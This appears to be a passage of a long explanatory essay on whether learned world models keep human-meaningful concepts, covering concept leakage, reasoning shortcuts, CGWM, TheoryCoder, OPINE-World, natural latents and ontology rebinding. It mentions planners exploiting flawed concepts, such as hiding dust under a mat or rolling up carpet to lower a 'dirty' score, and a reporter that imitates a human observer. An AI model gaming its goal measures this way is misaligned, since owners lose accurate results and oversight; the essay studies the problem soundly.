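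### A computer inside a chemistry simulator

The atomic agent's language was false of our world, so one might hope that a more accurate language would be safe. *The optimizer won’t just guess your intended semantics*, a post that credits its main example to Vivek Hebbar, describes a case where the language is nearly right. Programmers write a quantum chemistry simulator, QC, and don't allow training to change it. The learning algorithm chooses only the starting state s₀ and a *bridging law* b, which turns the simulated state at any moment into a predicted observation:

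sₜ₊₁ = QC(sₜ)
prediction at time t = b(sₜ)

It searches for an s₀ and a b that reproduce all the recorded observations. The programmers wrote QC, so they know how to read every sₜ and expect to find diamonds in it.

But enough simulated chemicals can form a computer, so the search may find a starting state in which the particles make up a computer running a different physics program, with b reading the answers from the computer's memory. This could predict better than using the chemistry software as intended, because the inner program need not describe every particle in the same detail and could include gravity, which the chemistry software leaves out. The programmers could then identify every atom in sₜ correctly and find only the computer's circuits.

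Programmers might try to forbid computers in the starting state. The post predicts that this still wouldn't restore the intended meaning, because many more combinations of s₀ and b seem to use the simulator in unintended ways than in the intended one, though this is an intuition rather than a proof. Fixing b in advance wouldn't be enough either, since the atomic agent had a fixed rule for turning simulated light into webcam data and still ended up with a computer.

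The learner has a reason to build a computer partly because it must describe everything at one level. Arbital points out that a practical agent would think about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. A language with several levels would make most of the world easier to describe, so the learner would have less reason to build a computer. However, the article reports that nobody had yet proposed a way to do probability theory with multi-level maps, even for a machine with unlimited computing power.

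### When the structure leaves no choice

*The optimizer won’t just guess your intended semantics* does not conclude that the approach is hopeless. Its example of success is the convolutional network, which processes an image by applying the same small set of weights w at every position:

hᵢ = Σₖ wₖ · xᵢ₊ₖ

If the whole image shifts by one place, the new input at position i is the old input at position i − 1. The new output at i is then Σₖ wₖ · xᵢ₋₁₊ₖ, which is hᵢ₋₁, the old output shifted by one place. This holds for every choice of weights (apart from effects at the edge of the image), so training can't produce a layer that treats a cup on the left differently from the same cup on the right. Unlike the chemistry simulator, which allowed many uses besides the intended one, a convolution can only be used as intended.

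That guarantee applies to a symmetry, not to a concept like "dirty". A convolutional network can respond to dirt in the same way everywhere without making it clear which of its numbers represents dirt. Still, a strict layout can narrow down which numbers represent a concept, as it did in the Sokoban network.

A commenter on the post proposes keeping the language general by having programmers look for information that many good hypotheses share, instead of trying to read any one of them. The commenter reasons that a concept such as "strawberry" should still apply after the learner revises its model of physics, so it should not depend on the details of one hypothesis. The commenter accepts that this doesn't solve the whole problem. One difficulty is that all good hypotheses also share their predictions of the sensor readings, since this is what makes them good. Programmers looking for shared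 information would therefore find "the sensor will report dirt" at least as easily as "dirty".

### Parts that training puts to other uses

Designers of practical neural networks have met the same problem. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 paper on the LSTM, a network with special cells for storing information over time, describes what it calls the "abuse problem". Early in training, the network can reduce its error without storing information over time, so it may use a memory cell merely to add a constant. More recently, Anthropic tried a new activation function to encourage each unit to represent a single concept. According to *The optimizer won’t just guess your intended semantics*, the attempt failed, and the team moved on to sparse autoencoders.

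A *concept bottleneck model* is a more direct attempt to assign meanings. One network turns the input into a short list of named concepts, and a second network must make its prediction from that list alone. People label the concepts in the training data, so the designers know which number should mean "dirty". Training minimises two errors together:

L = L_prediction + λ · L_concepts

The trouble is that a concept's value is usually a number between 0 and 1, which can carry more than a yes or no. Suppose the system has to predict how long a spot will take to clean, and its only concept, c, is "dirty". Dirty carpet takes 40 seconds, dirty tiles take 20, and a clean floor takes none. Joint training can arrive at this:

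| Floor | c, "dirty" | Prediction: relu(1000c − 940) |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty carpet | 0.98 | 40 seconds |
| Dirty tiles | 0.96 | 20 seconds |
| Clean | 0.01 | 0 seconds |

The concept is always right when rounded to 0 or 1, but its second decimal place also gives the second network information about the floor's material. This is *leakage*, in which information that the designers did not intend passes through a concept that looks correct. If a programmer raises c from 0.96 to 1 to make the model certain that the tiles are dirty, it predicts 60 seconds, which is wrong for any floor. A planner that tries to minimize c can also lower it slightly by rolling up the carpet.

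A larger λ won't necessarily stop this, because the first network can use 0.998 and 0.996 instead, and the second can compute relu(10,000c − 9,940). Forcing c to be exactly 0 or 1 stops it here, but then the model must predict the same time for both dirty floors. Its best prediction is 30 seconds, which is always wrong by 10 seconds. The designers could recover the lost accuracy by adding "carpet" to the list of concepts, if they realised it mattered.

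### A label that fits sixteen meanings

Labelling every concept takes a lot of work, so researchers also try to fix what the concepts mean with rules. A network predicts a value for each concept, fixed code combines the values according to a known rule, and training compares only the final answer with a label. If several meanings for the concepts give correct answers under the rule, the network can learn the wrong one, which researchers call a *reasoning shortcut*.

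The two-square floor provides an example small enough to check completely. Let a be 1 if the left square is dirty and b be 1 if the right one is. The label is a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one square is dirty. Now suppose the network uses 1 for clean and 0 for dirty:

| True a, b | Label | Flipped a, b | XOR of the flipped values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
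| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The last column always matches the label, because (1 − a) + (1 − b) = 2 − (a + b), which is odd exactly when a + b is odd. The flipped network therefore has zero error, and no amount of further data of this kind would reveal the flip. A planner that used this network to minimise a + b would make both squares dirty.

There are other wrong solutions too. If the network computes a from the whole floor, a can be any of the 16 functions of the two squares. Each of them gives the right label every time if the network sets b to a XOR the label. Only one of these 16 solutions is the intended one. If the layout lets the network use only the left square for a and only the right square for b, two solutions remain, the intended one and the flip. Labelling the left square on a single floor is then enough to rule out the flip.

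A rule about actions can also exclude the flipped network. Suppose the programmers know that sucking leaves the square clean. The flipped network outputs 1 after every successful suck, but the rule requires 0, so training can reject that network without anyone labelling a square.

### Concept-Grounded World Models

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) builds a whole model on this principle. The Concept-Grounded World Model, or CGWM, plays small grid games. In the hardest version of one game, Two Rooms, the player has to step on a button to open a door, go through it to a goal, and avoid lava. The six concepts are agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door. A trained encoder takes the image and gives each concept a truth value between 0 and 1 in each square. The part that predicts the next state has no trained weights and applies rules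 that the programmers wrote, such as "an agent that moves right enters the next square unless there is a wall or a closed door".

For each recorded game, the encoder receives three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent eventually reached the goal, whether it eventually stepped on lava, and whether the door eventually opened. People don't label the individual squares. A 40-move game in Two Rooms has 41 images of 135 squares each, with 33,210 truth values in total, and the three labels alone leave nearly all of those values undetermined.

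The rest comes from rules in *temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Some rules must hold in every game. There is always exactly one agent, for instance, and the agent never occupies a wall. To train a network with such rules, Andreoni and colleagues replace true and false with degrees of truth:

not p = 1 − p
p and q = p · q
p or q = p + q − pq

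"Always" is then a long "and" over the steps of the game, and "eventually" is a long "or" over them. If the encoder gives a square 0.9 for "agent" and 0.2 for "wall", the rule against standing in walls is true at that square to degree 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82. Training changes the encoder's weights to raise the degree of truth of all the rules. It also requires the predicted next state to match the state the encoder computes from the next image.

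A network can satisfy some of these rules unhelpfully, by making their "if" part false. Under one rule, if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, and the next square isn't the door, then that square is a wall. An encoder can satisfy this rule by identifying the walls, but also by marking every square as having no agent. Andreoni and colleagues therefore block the training signal to the "if" part of such rules. They also discourage the encoder from outputting values near 0 or 1 too early.

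With both precautions, CGWM detects the concepts almost perfectly. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, was 1.00 in Two Rooms after training on 200 or more games and 0.98 after 50. Without the block, the score was 0.25 even after 3,200 games. A rival system with the same rules and labels reached 0.78, so good rules aren't enough without a suitable training method.

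The runs that failed without the precautions got stuck before they had satisfied the rules, whereas in the XOR flip, training succeeds completely and the meaning is still wrong. In the other game, Ice Slider, seven of ten runs without the second precaution satisfied the rules, and all seven found the right concepts. So for these games, the rules seem strict enough to leave only the intended meaning.

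### Planning by climbing towards a formula

CGWM plans with the same logic. Its goal is the formula "eventually, the agent is at the goal". A plan begins as a table of adjustable numbers, one for each move at each step. The model turns these into degrees of truth for the moves, applies its rules step by step, then calculates how true the goal formula is. Every operation is smooth enough to have a gradient, so the planner can work out which small changes to the table would make the formula truer. It adjusts 128 plans in parallel, 300 times each, adding noise to escape dead ends, and carries out the best one.

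Andreoni and colleagues compared it with LeWM, a black-box model whose predictor is a neural network. The percentages are of test levels solved:

| Test | CGWM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms with a button and a door | 100.0% | 37.8% |
| Two Rooms with a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100.0% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, no spare moves | 100.0% | 3.6% |

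In some ways the comparison favoured LeWM. It received a reward signal at every step and a new image of the board after every five moves, while CGWM planned once from the first image. But CGWM had the exact rules of each game, including new ones for the moving door, while LeWM had to learn the rules from data and had no advance information about the door. A fairer test of robustness kept the rules the same and tripled the amount of lava. CGWM solved 88.4% of those levels, and LeWM rarely reached the goal.

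The comparison also measures whether concepts stay readable in imagined futures, which is rarely measured. A linear probe on LeWM, trained with the true concepts, read single images as accurately as CGWM did. Both models then predicted 40 moves ahead without receiving new images. For the agent and the door, the probe's score fell from 1.00 to 0.86, or to 0.57 when LeWM had trained on only 50 games. CGWM's corresponding scores were 1.00 and 0.98. A programmer who checked the probe only on real images would have missed this difference, which matters because a planner depends on imagined futures.

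All this depends on the strong assumptions that the programmers know every rule of the game, that chance plays no part, and that a single image shows everything that matters. The vacuum cleaner breaks the last assumption because its sensor covers only one square at a time. The images are also easy because these games divide neatly into squares. This lets the encoder judge each square from its own 8 × 8 pixels, which excludes many wrong solutions, as a convolution does. Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning shortcuts may appear when knowledge is less complete.

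### Models written as program code

If nobody knows the rules, a language model can try to write them. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) introduced TheoryCoder, which learns a game as a Python program. It takes up to ten random actions and gives the results to GPT-4o, which writes a function that predicts the next state. A planner then uses this function. When a prediction is wrong, GPT-4o receives the predicted and actual results and revises the code. In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, for example, players can push words together to form the sentence "rock is flag", which turns the rock into a flag. The first program predicted that the rock would stay a rock, and GPT-4o revised it to include the rule.

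TheoryCoder plans at two levels, making it a small practical case of the multi-level maps that Arbital called for. The upper level contains abstract actions such as `move_to(agent, flag)`, with their preconditions and effects. The lower level contains single steps. A *predicate*, a short function that returns true or false, connects the two levels. For example, `overlapping(agent, flag)` checks whether both objects have the same coordinates, and the planner searches for steps that make it true. TheoryCoder did substantially better than language models that planned directly. However, people wrote all the abstract actions and predicates, and TheoryCoder learned only the lower-level program.

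*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes TheoryCoder-2, in which the language model writes the abstractions too. People supply a description of the goal and a few toy examples, such as an action "eat" that changes "not eaten" to "eaten". The system can reuse what it has learned. On one level that combined earlier skills, it used 1,961 tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes), while WorldCoder, an earlier system without abstractions, used 119,330. TheoryCoder-2 solved two of the three such levels, and no rival solved both of those.

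Both versions still receive the state as text with the objects already named, which removes the hardest part of the problem, since nobody has to find "door" in an image. But a good name does not guarantee the right meaning. When the game listed doors as `open_door` or `closed_door`, the language model wrote predicates based on the wrong assumption that an open door would disappear from the list. The researchers could see the mistake because the concept was a few lines of code. They changed the format to give each door the properties "closed" and "locked", and the predicates came out right.

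### Learning from pixels

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) goes further by starting from pixels. It tests its system on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players get no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal. Claude Opus 4.8 writes Python code that divides the image into objects, predicts each action's effects, encodes a guess about the goal, and searches for a plan. It also keeps notes in English on theories it hasn't confirmed. A statistical record shows which kinds of object and action have given mixed or too few results, so that the system can test them.

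OPINE-World scored 78.4% on a measure that compares its number of actions with people's, and finished 20 of the 25 games. Claude Opus 4.8 alone scored 1.5%. Courtis and colleagues note that an NVIDIA system built on a stronger language model has a reported score of 85.1%. Without the statistical record, OPINE-World's score fell to 58.2%. The drop was largest in games where it kept repeating familiar actions and never discovered an interaction it needed to make progress.

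Python can express any computation, so the restriction to code gives no more protection in principle than the chemistry simulator did. A program could fit the past perfectly by looking up each recorded move. OPINE-World rejects programs that refer to the file of recorded data, and at intervals another copy of the language model reviews the code for numbers that fit only one layout. The code probably stays readable mostly because a language model writes it. A language model that has learned from human programs tends to write functions about doors and players, whereas a search through all possible programs would have no such tendency.

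Readable code can still be wrong. In one game, OPINE-World inferred that filling three cups would win. It filled all three, got no reward, and dropped the theory. In another game, Courtis and colleagues tested learned programs on 100,000 moves that the system had not seen. On average, the programs predicted every object correctly for 83.9% of the moves. If errors were independent from move to move, a ten-move plan would go entirely as predicted about 17% of the time. OPINE-World checks the result of each move and abandons the plan when a result differs from its prediction, but this can't undo harm already done, such as a robot knocking over a vase.

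### What a readable model costs

Few of these comparisons isolate the price of readability. CGWM did better than a black box but had the rules of the game, and OPINE-World did better than a bare language model but used up to two billion tokens on a single game. One experiment by Courtis and colleagues comes closer. They gave several versions of the system the same 757 recorded actions and changed how it had to organise its code:

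| Organisation of the code | Unseen moves predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Flexible, guided by the statistical record | 83.9% |
| One large function for all the rules | 73.2% |
| Separate rules for each type of object | 64.4% |

Separate rules are arguably the tidiest arrangement for a reader, who could look up "door" and find everything that doors do. But they gave the worst predictions, because many effects involve several objects at once. The size of this gap is uncertain, since each version was run only five times and results varied widely between runs. Even the best version's programs were long, averaging about 1,000 lines for one game.

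Building a readable model can also take more tokens than planning directly when the task is simple. On an easy maze called Labyrinth, TheoryCoder-2 used 21,378 tokens to build its model and solve the game, while a language model that planned directly used 5,173. Over all 13 tasks, TheoryCoder-2 used fewer tokens, about 122,000 compared with 157,000, because it reused its abstractions. Building a readable model seems worthwhile when the planner will need it again.

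In return, the design guarantees some properties that are hard to establish in an ordinary network. CGWM's predictor receives only the named concepts, so its predictions depend on them. A programmer who changes "wall" in one square changes every prediction that should follow, and doesn't have to look for a second copy elsewhere. Leakage doesn't affect the predictions the way it did for the carpet, because no later network can learn to decode it. Programmers can also write a new goal as a formula without retraining, although all the planning tests used the same goal.

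A model whose concepts are fixed before training can't represent anything outside the chosen vocabulary. If nobody included "dust under the mat", the model treats dust swept under the mat as removed, and its planner will hide dust there. Andreoni and colleagues suggest adding learned, continuous parts to cover what the rules leave out. Those parts could represent the hidden dust, but programmers would have to search them for it with probes and interventions. Training the concepts and the new parts together could also bring back leakage.

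## Whether concepts match ours and keep their meaning

A programmer who attaches a goal to a concept inside a learned model assumes that the model has a counterpart of the human concept and that this counterpart will keep its meaning as the model continues to learn. If either assumption is false, a robot may protect whatever its goal function labels "vase" and still let the real vase break.

### Why different learners might share concepts

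According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the world favours some ways of summarising it, so different learners arrive at many of the same concepts. Ruthenis relies on this hypothesis in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*. He expects an AI trained on a familiar subject to form concepts that people already have, and one trained on a new subject to form concepts that people would have reached themselves.

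How babies learn words gives the hypothesis some support. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples. That is too few to pick out one meaning from every possible way of grouping things, so a baby must already have a short list of likely meanings, much like its parents' list. But babies and their parents have the same kind of brain, so this is weaker evidence about neural networks.

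Ruthenis also argues that an AI's concepts would share a format, which programmers could decode once instead of deciphering each concept separately. He expects two complex, specialised systems that work together to develop a channel for exchanging information in a stable format. A model of the world has to serve many such systems, including a planner, and the facts a planner will need can't be predicted. For example, an AI might play chess against someone while arguing with them. Their moves might show how they think, and the argument might distract them from the board, so the planner has to combine facts about both.

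This argument supports consistency better than it supports a match with human concepts. A company can keep all its records in one format that no outsider can read. The format could also differ from one network to the next, as the important attention heads did between copies of GPT-2 small. Even the evidence for consistency is weak so far. Ruthenis acknowledges that when researchers edited a fact about cheese in a language model, the change did not carry over to particular kinds of cheese.

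### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which a match is certain. A *latent* is a variable that a model does not observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. Let X₁ and X₂ be observations of two parts of the world. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)
redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that, given Λ, one part provides no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

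The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. Once the gas has settled, measuring any fair-sized portion gives almost exactly the same temperature. Someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion from the movements of the molecules in a distant one.

Now suppose that a person and a machine assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. If the person's latent is also natural, Wentworth and Lorell prove that the machine's latent determines it:

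Λ_person = g(Λ_machine)

Some such function g exists no matter which latent the machine uses. Either portion of gas is enough to determine the temperature, so the two portions have the temperature in common. The machine's latent accounts for everything they have in common, so it must contain the temperature.

Only natural latents come with this guarantee. The machine could use a copy of X₁ as its latent, because once X₁ is known, seeing it again reveals nothing more about X₂. It could also use a copy of X₂. For a human concept to be recoverable from the machine's latent in both cases, it must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

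The result also holds approximately. If the machine's latent misses mediation by ε₁ bits and the person's misses redundancy by ε₂ bits, the machine's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the person's. Wentworth and Lorell apply this bound to a coin of unknown bias. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. The batches are exactly independent given the bias, so ε₁ is 0 for a model that represents the coin by its bias. That model therefore leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority.

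They also treat the bias itself as a natural latent between two large batches, but here the approximation is looser. A thousand flips determine the bias only to within about 0.03, so one batch isn't enough to work it out to three decimal places. If we round it to the nearest tenth, the batches usually agree on it, but each still carries information about the other that the rounded figure leaves out. A portion of gas contains so many molecules that the corresponding error is too small to matter.

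### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem still applies to a machine that uses a copy of X₁ as its latent, even though that machine might have no separate variable for temperature. In the terms used earlier for "dirty", the theorem guarantees that a concept is encoded, but not that a simple function can read it or that the model uses it. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect more than encoding. A natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity would tend to keep it. A system that must cope with losing some inputs would also tend to track it, because the remaining inputs still reveal it.

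The theorem assumes that the person and the machine make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and divide the observations into those two parts in the same way. This excludes some cases that matter for planning. MuZero, for example, does not predict observations, so the theorem can't guarantee that a robot built like it represents the vase.

Redundancy is a problem in the vacuum cleaner example. If two cameras both show the dirt on a floor, visible dirt may be a natural latent of the two images. Dust under the mat can't be one, because it appears in neither image. People who anticipated this could instead choose two records that each reveal the dust, such as the weight of the mat and a photograph taken with the mat lifted.

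### Evidence from trained networks

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*: as networks grow, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. One of their tests used pictures with captions. For each item i, an image model finds the k most similar pictures, and a language model finds the k most similar captions. If I(i) and T(i) are the two sets of neighbours, the score for that item is

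|I(i) ∩ T(i)| / k

and the overall score is the average over all items. A score of 1 means that the models always choose the same neighbours. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs, with k set to 10, and found that stronger language models agreed better with image models.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Certain measures give unrelated networks a positive score when their internal states contain many numbers and the test contains few examples. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that each picture had the wrong caption, and measured how high the scores went by chance. After this correction, the convergence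 in overall structure largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

The agreement on neighbours also depends on the size of the test. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared the same 1,024 items with much larger collections:

| Items to choose neighbours from | Score for 10 neighbours | Score for 1 neighbour |
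|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a small collection, both models may match a picture of a car to the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the image model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they differ. Scores in the large collections are lower but still thousands of times higher than chance, and agreement held steady when the researchers let k grow to 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Two models of the same kind, such as two image models, continued to agree in the larger collections.

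They also found that agreement with image models had stopped improving in newer language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that agreement keeps improving if the captions are clean and informative enough. Even then, image and language models agree much less with each other than models of the same kind do.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming". That seems fair for broad categories but not for finer distinctions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that what two models share depends on the criterion for comparing them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that show convergence and those that don't differ in more than scale, so the contrast isn't simply between local and global structure.

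This is somewhat encouraging for a programmer, because a capable model will probably distinguish vases from floors. But a goal about clean floors also requires the model to draw the boundary of "clean" in the right place, and two models can agree on most neighbours while drawing that boundary differently. These tests also mostly compare networks that process pictures or text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence remains largely unexplored in models that predict the results of actions, which are the models a planner needs.

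### A translation too long to use

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth suggests that he and Yudkowsky disagree about AI mainly because Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. As Wentworth understands him, Yudkowsky expects AI systems to have concepts unlike ours where it matters most. In the extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit in the system. Wentworth considers a milder version more realistic, in which the translation fits but is so long that programmers would need very high precision to put it in place.

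A rough calculation shows that longer translations take more labels to find. If a translation takes L bits to write down, there are 2ᴸ candidates of that length, and a yes-or-no label can't be relied on to rule out more than half of them. Programmers with no other reason to prefer one candidate would therefore need at least L labels. That is practical if L is 1,000, since someone could label 1,000 floors in an afternoon, but not if L is a billion. With too few labels, a wrong translation may fit them all, like the reporter that imitates a person watching the vault's camera.

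One commenter on Wentworth's post, arguing the sceptical side, expects the mismatch to vary by subject. An AI might well have a concept of electrons. Its concepts of possible actions would match ours less well, and concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings would match least. The commenter places human values in this last group. Our concept of "easy to understand" is another example, because it depends on how much effort understanding takes us, and an AI may have nothing like effort.

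Another commenter replies that a system that predicts people would need to represent what they value. For example, knowing the right answer helps in predicting the mistakes a maths class will make. The system's own goals could still be quite different, but programmers would have a concept of human values to look for. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10–20%.

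### When carbon atoms become nuclei

Even if a model starts with the right concept, further learning can change how it represents that concept. Arbital calls the resulting difficulty the *utility rebinding problem*. For example, the goal function that counted diamond looked for type-6 atoms with four type-6 neighbours. The agent that used it could not consider new physics, and came to believe in a computer built of atoms.

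If the model can instead learn nuclear physics, it describes nuclei by their numbers of protons and neutrons, and nothing in it has a type. The old rule then counts zero diamonds in every possible future, so the planner has no reason to prefer one plan to another. A person would simply replace "type 6" with "six protons", but Arbital reports that nobody had proposed a general formula for making such changes.

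Ordinary learning could cause the same trouble much earlier. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's network begins with one number for dirt on the left square and another for dirt on the right. After more training, it uses the first number for dirt on the square where the machine stands and the second for dirt on the other square. The planner would still check the first number to decide whether the left square is clean, so it could move to a clean right square and wrongly treat the goal as met. The network's predictions may have improved throughout, so testing them would not reveal the change.

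Natural latents offer some hope, because the theorem that applies to a person and a machine also applies to one model before and after it learns. De Blanc describes an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature through the movement of atoms. The agent then learns a quantum model, which may not mention atoms. If the new model still predicts the same measurements in two parts of the region and accounts for how they are related, its latents must approximately determine the temperature, though someone still has to find the function that computes the temperature from them.

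### Translating the old goal

De Blanc's 2011 method, which let the corridor agent keep its goal when a fifth place appeared, is meant to find such a function automatically, as an ontology map from the new model to the old one.

He sets three requirements for the map. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. It should match the models exactly if their structures are the same, and almost exactly if their structures are nearly the same.

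He also observes that translating a place into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true for the ends of the corridor but not for the middle of the longer corridor, which returns to itself with a probability of only about 0.28 and otherwise almost always becomes one of its neighbours. The agent's goal was about an end, so the error did no harm.

Other goals could lose more. Suppose the four-place corridor turns out to have forty places, ten within each old one, and the agent scored the old places 1, 2, 3 and 4 from left to right. If the map sends each new place to the old one that contains it, the last ten places all score 4, and the agent has no reason to walk to the end. The programmers may have wanted a score that rose smoothly along the corridor, or they may only have wanted the agent somewhere in the last section. The old goal fits both intentions. De Blanc's map can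 give probabilities, which might smooth the steps, but the method doesn't ensure that the new goal matches what the programmers meant.

A map based only on structure also can't distinguish things that behave alike. If an heirloom vase and a perfect copy have the same effect on every prediction, swapping them doesn't increase the map's error. De Blanc leaves open how to handle new sensors, time steps of a different length and continuous models, any of which could come with a robot upgrade.

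### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Sometimes the new model makes a distinction that the old goal never considered. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight neutrons. It forms the same chemical bonds, so it can form diamond. Here are two ways to carry the goal over:

| | Ordinary carbon | Carbon-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Count every nucleus with six protons | Counts | Counts |
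| Count only nuclei with six protons and six neutrons | Counts | Doesn't count |

If every diamond the programmers had considered was made of ordinary carbon, their earlier judgements fit both a goal that counts diamond made of carbon-14 and a goal that excludes it. Carbon-14 is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. The programmers can learn how it behaves by studying more physics, but whether they should count it depends on what they want the diamond for. Someone who wants hard drill bits might not care about the difference, while someone who wants diamonds to last a million years would.

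Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People usually apply "person" to whole human beings. When they break minds into parts, they find that chimpanzees have some of the relevant ones, such as empathy and the ability to plan, but lack others, such as recursive language. Two people can agree on all these facts and still disagree about how much a chimpanzee's interests should count. A program that rewrote "person" in terms of brain regions would have to use one answer or the other, perhaps without anybody noticing.

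Arbital suggests handling clear and unclear cases separately. A formal method might carry the goal over to ordinary carbon, where no one disputes the answer, and refer unclear cases to people. This makes a general method look more feasible, although the method must still recognise which cases are unclear.

### Learning the word again

In the comments on the Arbital article, Christiano objects that the problem comes from an unrealistic design. The system would learn what the word "programmer" refers to from its perceptions, rather than having programmers connect the word to a particular object in its model by hand. If its model of physics changed, it could relearn the reference the same way. More probably, its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its other beliefs and even help it work out the new physics.

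Christiano also thinks the diamond example encourages a bad strategy. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write out a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. He considers this a dead end for realistic goals and, almost as clearly, for diamond. He accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem, but he thinks the diamond example is a strange way to describe it.

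Programmers could follow his suggestion by keeping their labelled examples and training a new probe on them whenever the model changes. Each probe starts from the original examples, so errors don't build up as they can when programmers translate each new model into the one before it. If each translation preserved the right meaning 95% of the time and errors were independent, ten in a row would preserve it only about 60% of the time.

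But the new probe can recover only what those examples determine. If they contain no hidden dust, it may learn "looks clean" after every update, just as the first probe did. It may also move the concept's boundary in cases the examples don't cover, such as carbon-14, without anyone deciding that it should. Christiano's reply therefore works well for keeping a familiar concept, but less well for extending it.

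### Whether easy cases can settle hard ones

Some researchers have argued that no automatic method could safely extend concepts in this way. They imagine a method that takes a predictor and a limited set of cases that people can label with certainty, and returns a reporter. The reporter is always right when it answers "yes", and it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the original set.

People could then add the new case to the labelled set and run the method again, with a new predictor if necessary. Every "yes" would still be right. If the method could always find another case, people could repeat this until they had settled every question, including ones like whether to count carbon-14. But the first labels concerned only plain matters of fact, and it is hard to see how they could contain information about what people would want in situations they had never considered. The researchers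 therefore doubt that such a method can exist, though they have not proved this.

One objection is that repeating the method can't create information. If the tenth round settles a hard case correctly, the original labels and predictors already contained enough evidence to settle it. The researchers accept this. They use repetition to show how much the two properties would require, not as a practical way to learn.

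A more damaging objection is that the process could go on forever without reaching the hard cases. If each round covered half the remaining distance to some boundary, the process would keep adding new cases but never cross it. The process also requires perfect answers, which is unrealistic. If each round had a 0.1% chance of producing a wrong label, 1,000 rounds would produce at least one about 63% of the time, and later rounds would build on it.

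A planner may not need answers to hard cases. If a reporter answered "unclear" about carbon-14, the planner could still make diamonds from ordinary carbon. This is a reasonable way to avoid much of the problem, but the reporter still has to identify which cases are unclear. Suppose a machine can replace an object with its mirror image. A mirror-image vase would suit most owners, but a mirror-image medicine may not work. The change in shape is the same, so the reporter could not decide when to answer "unclear" from geometry alone. It would also need information about what people use the object for.

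### Inspecting again after each change

Programmers can take precautions before these problems are fully solved. According to Arbital, they may have to inspect a model again after each shift in its ontology. They could start by repeating the probe tests and transplants that located the concept, using stored examples.

They could also run the old and new versions on the same plans and compare the readings. For the robot in the hall, part of the comparison might look like this:

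| What the plan does to the vase | Reading before the update | Reading after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it untouched | Whole | Whole |
| Knocks it to pieces | Broken | Broken |
| Leaves it standing with a crack | Broken | Whole |

If the stored examples contained only intact and shattered vases, both versions would pass the first test, and only the comparison would reveal the change. The owner can then say which reading they want for a cracked vase. The most useful plans to compare are those the planner now rates much higher than before, because a shifted concept could change what the robot does in those cases. A comparison can't reveal a mistake that both versions share, so the owner also needs to check some results directly.

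Whether programmers can keep up depends on how the model learns. Arbital describes the problem as more manageable if people can read the changes quickly enough, or if routine updates don't change the relevant level of description. If the model changes after every observation, programmers have no time to inspect it. They could let a copy of the model learn while the planner keeps using the last version they checked, but the robot would then sometimes act on old information. If the owner moved the vase on Monday and the programmers approved the next version on Tuesday, the robot would avoid the wrong part of the hall until then, unless it had another way to record where the vase was.
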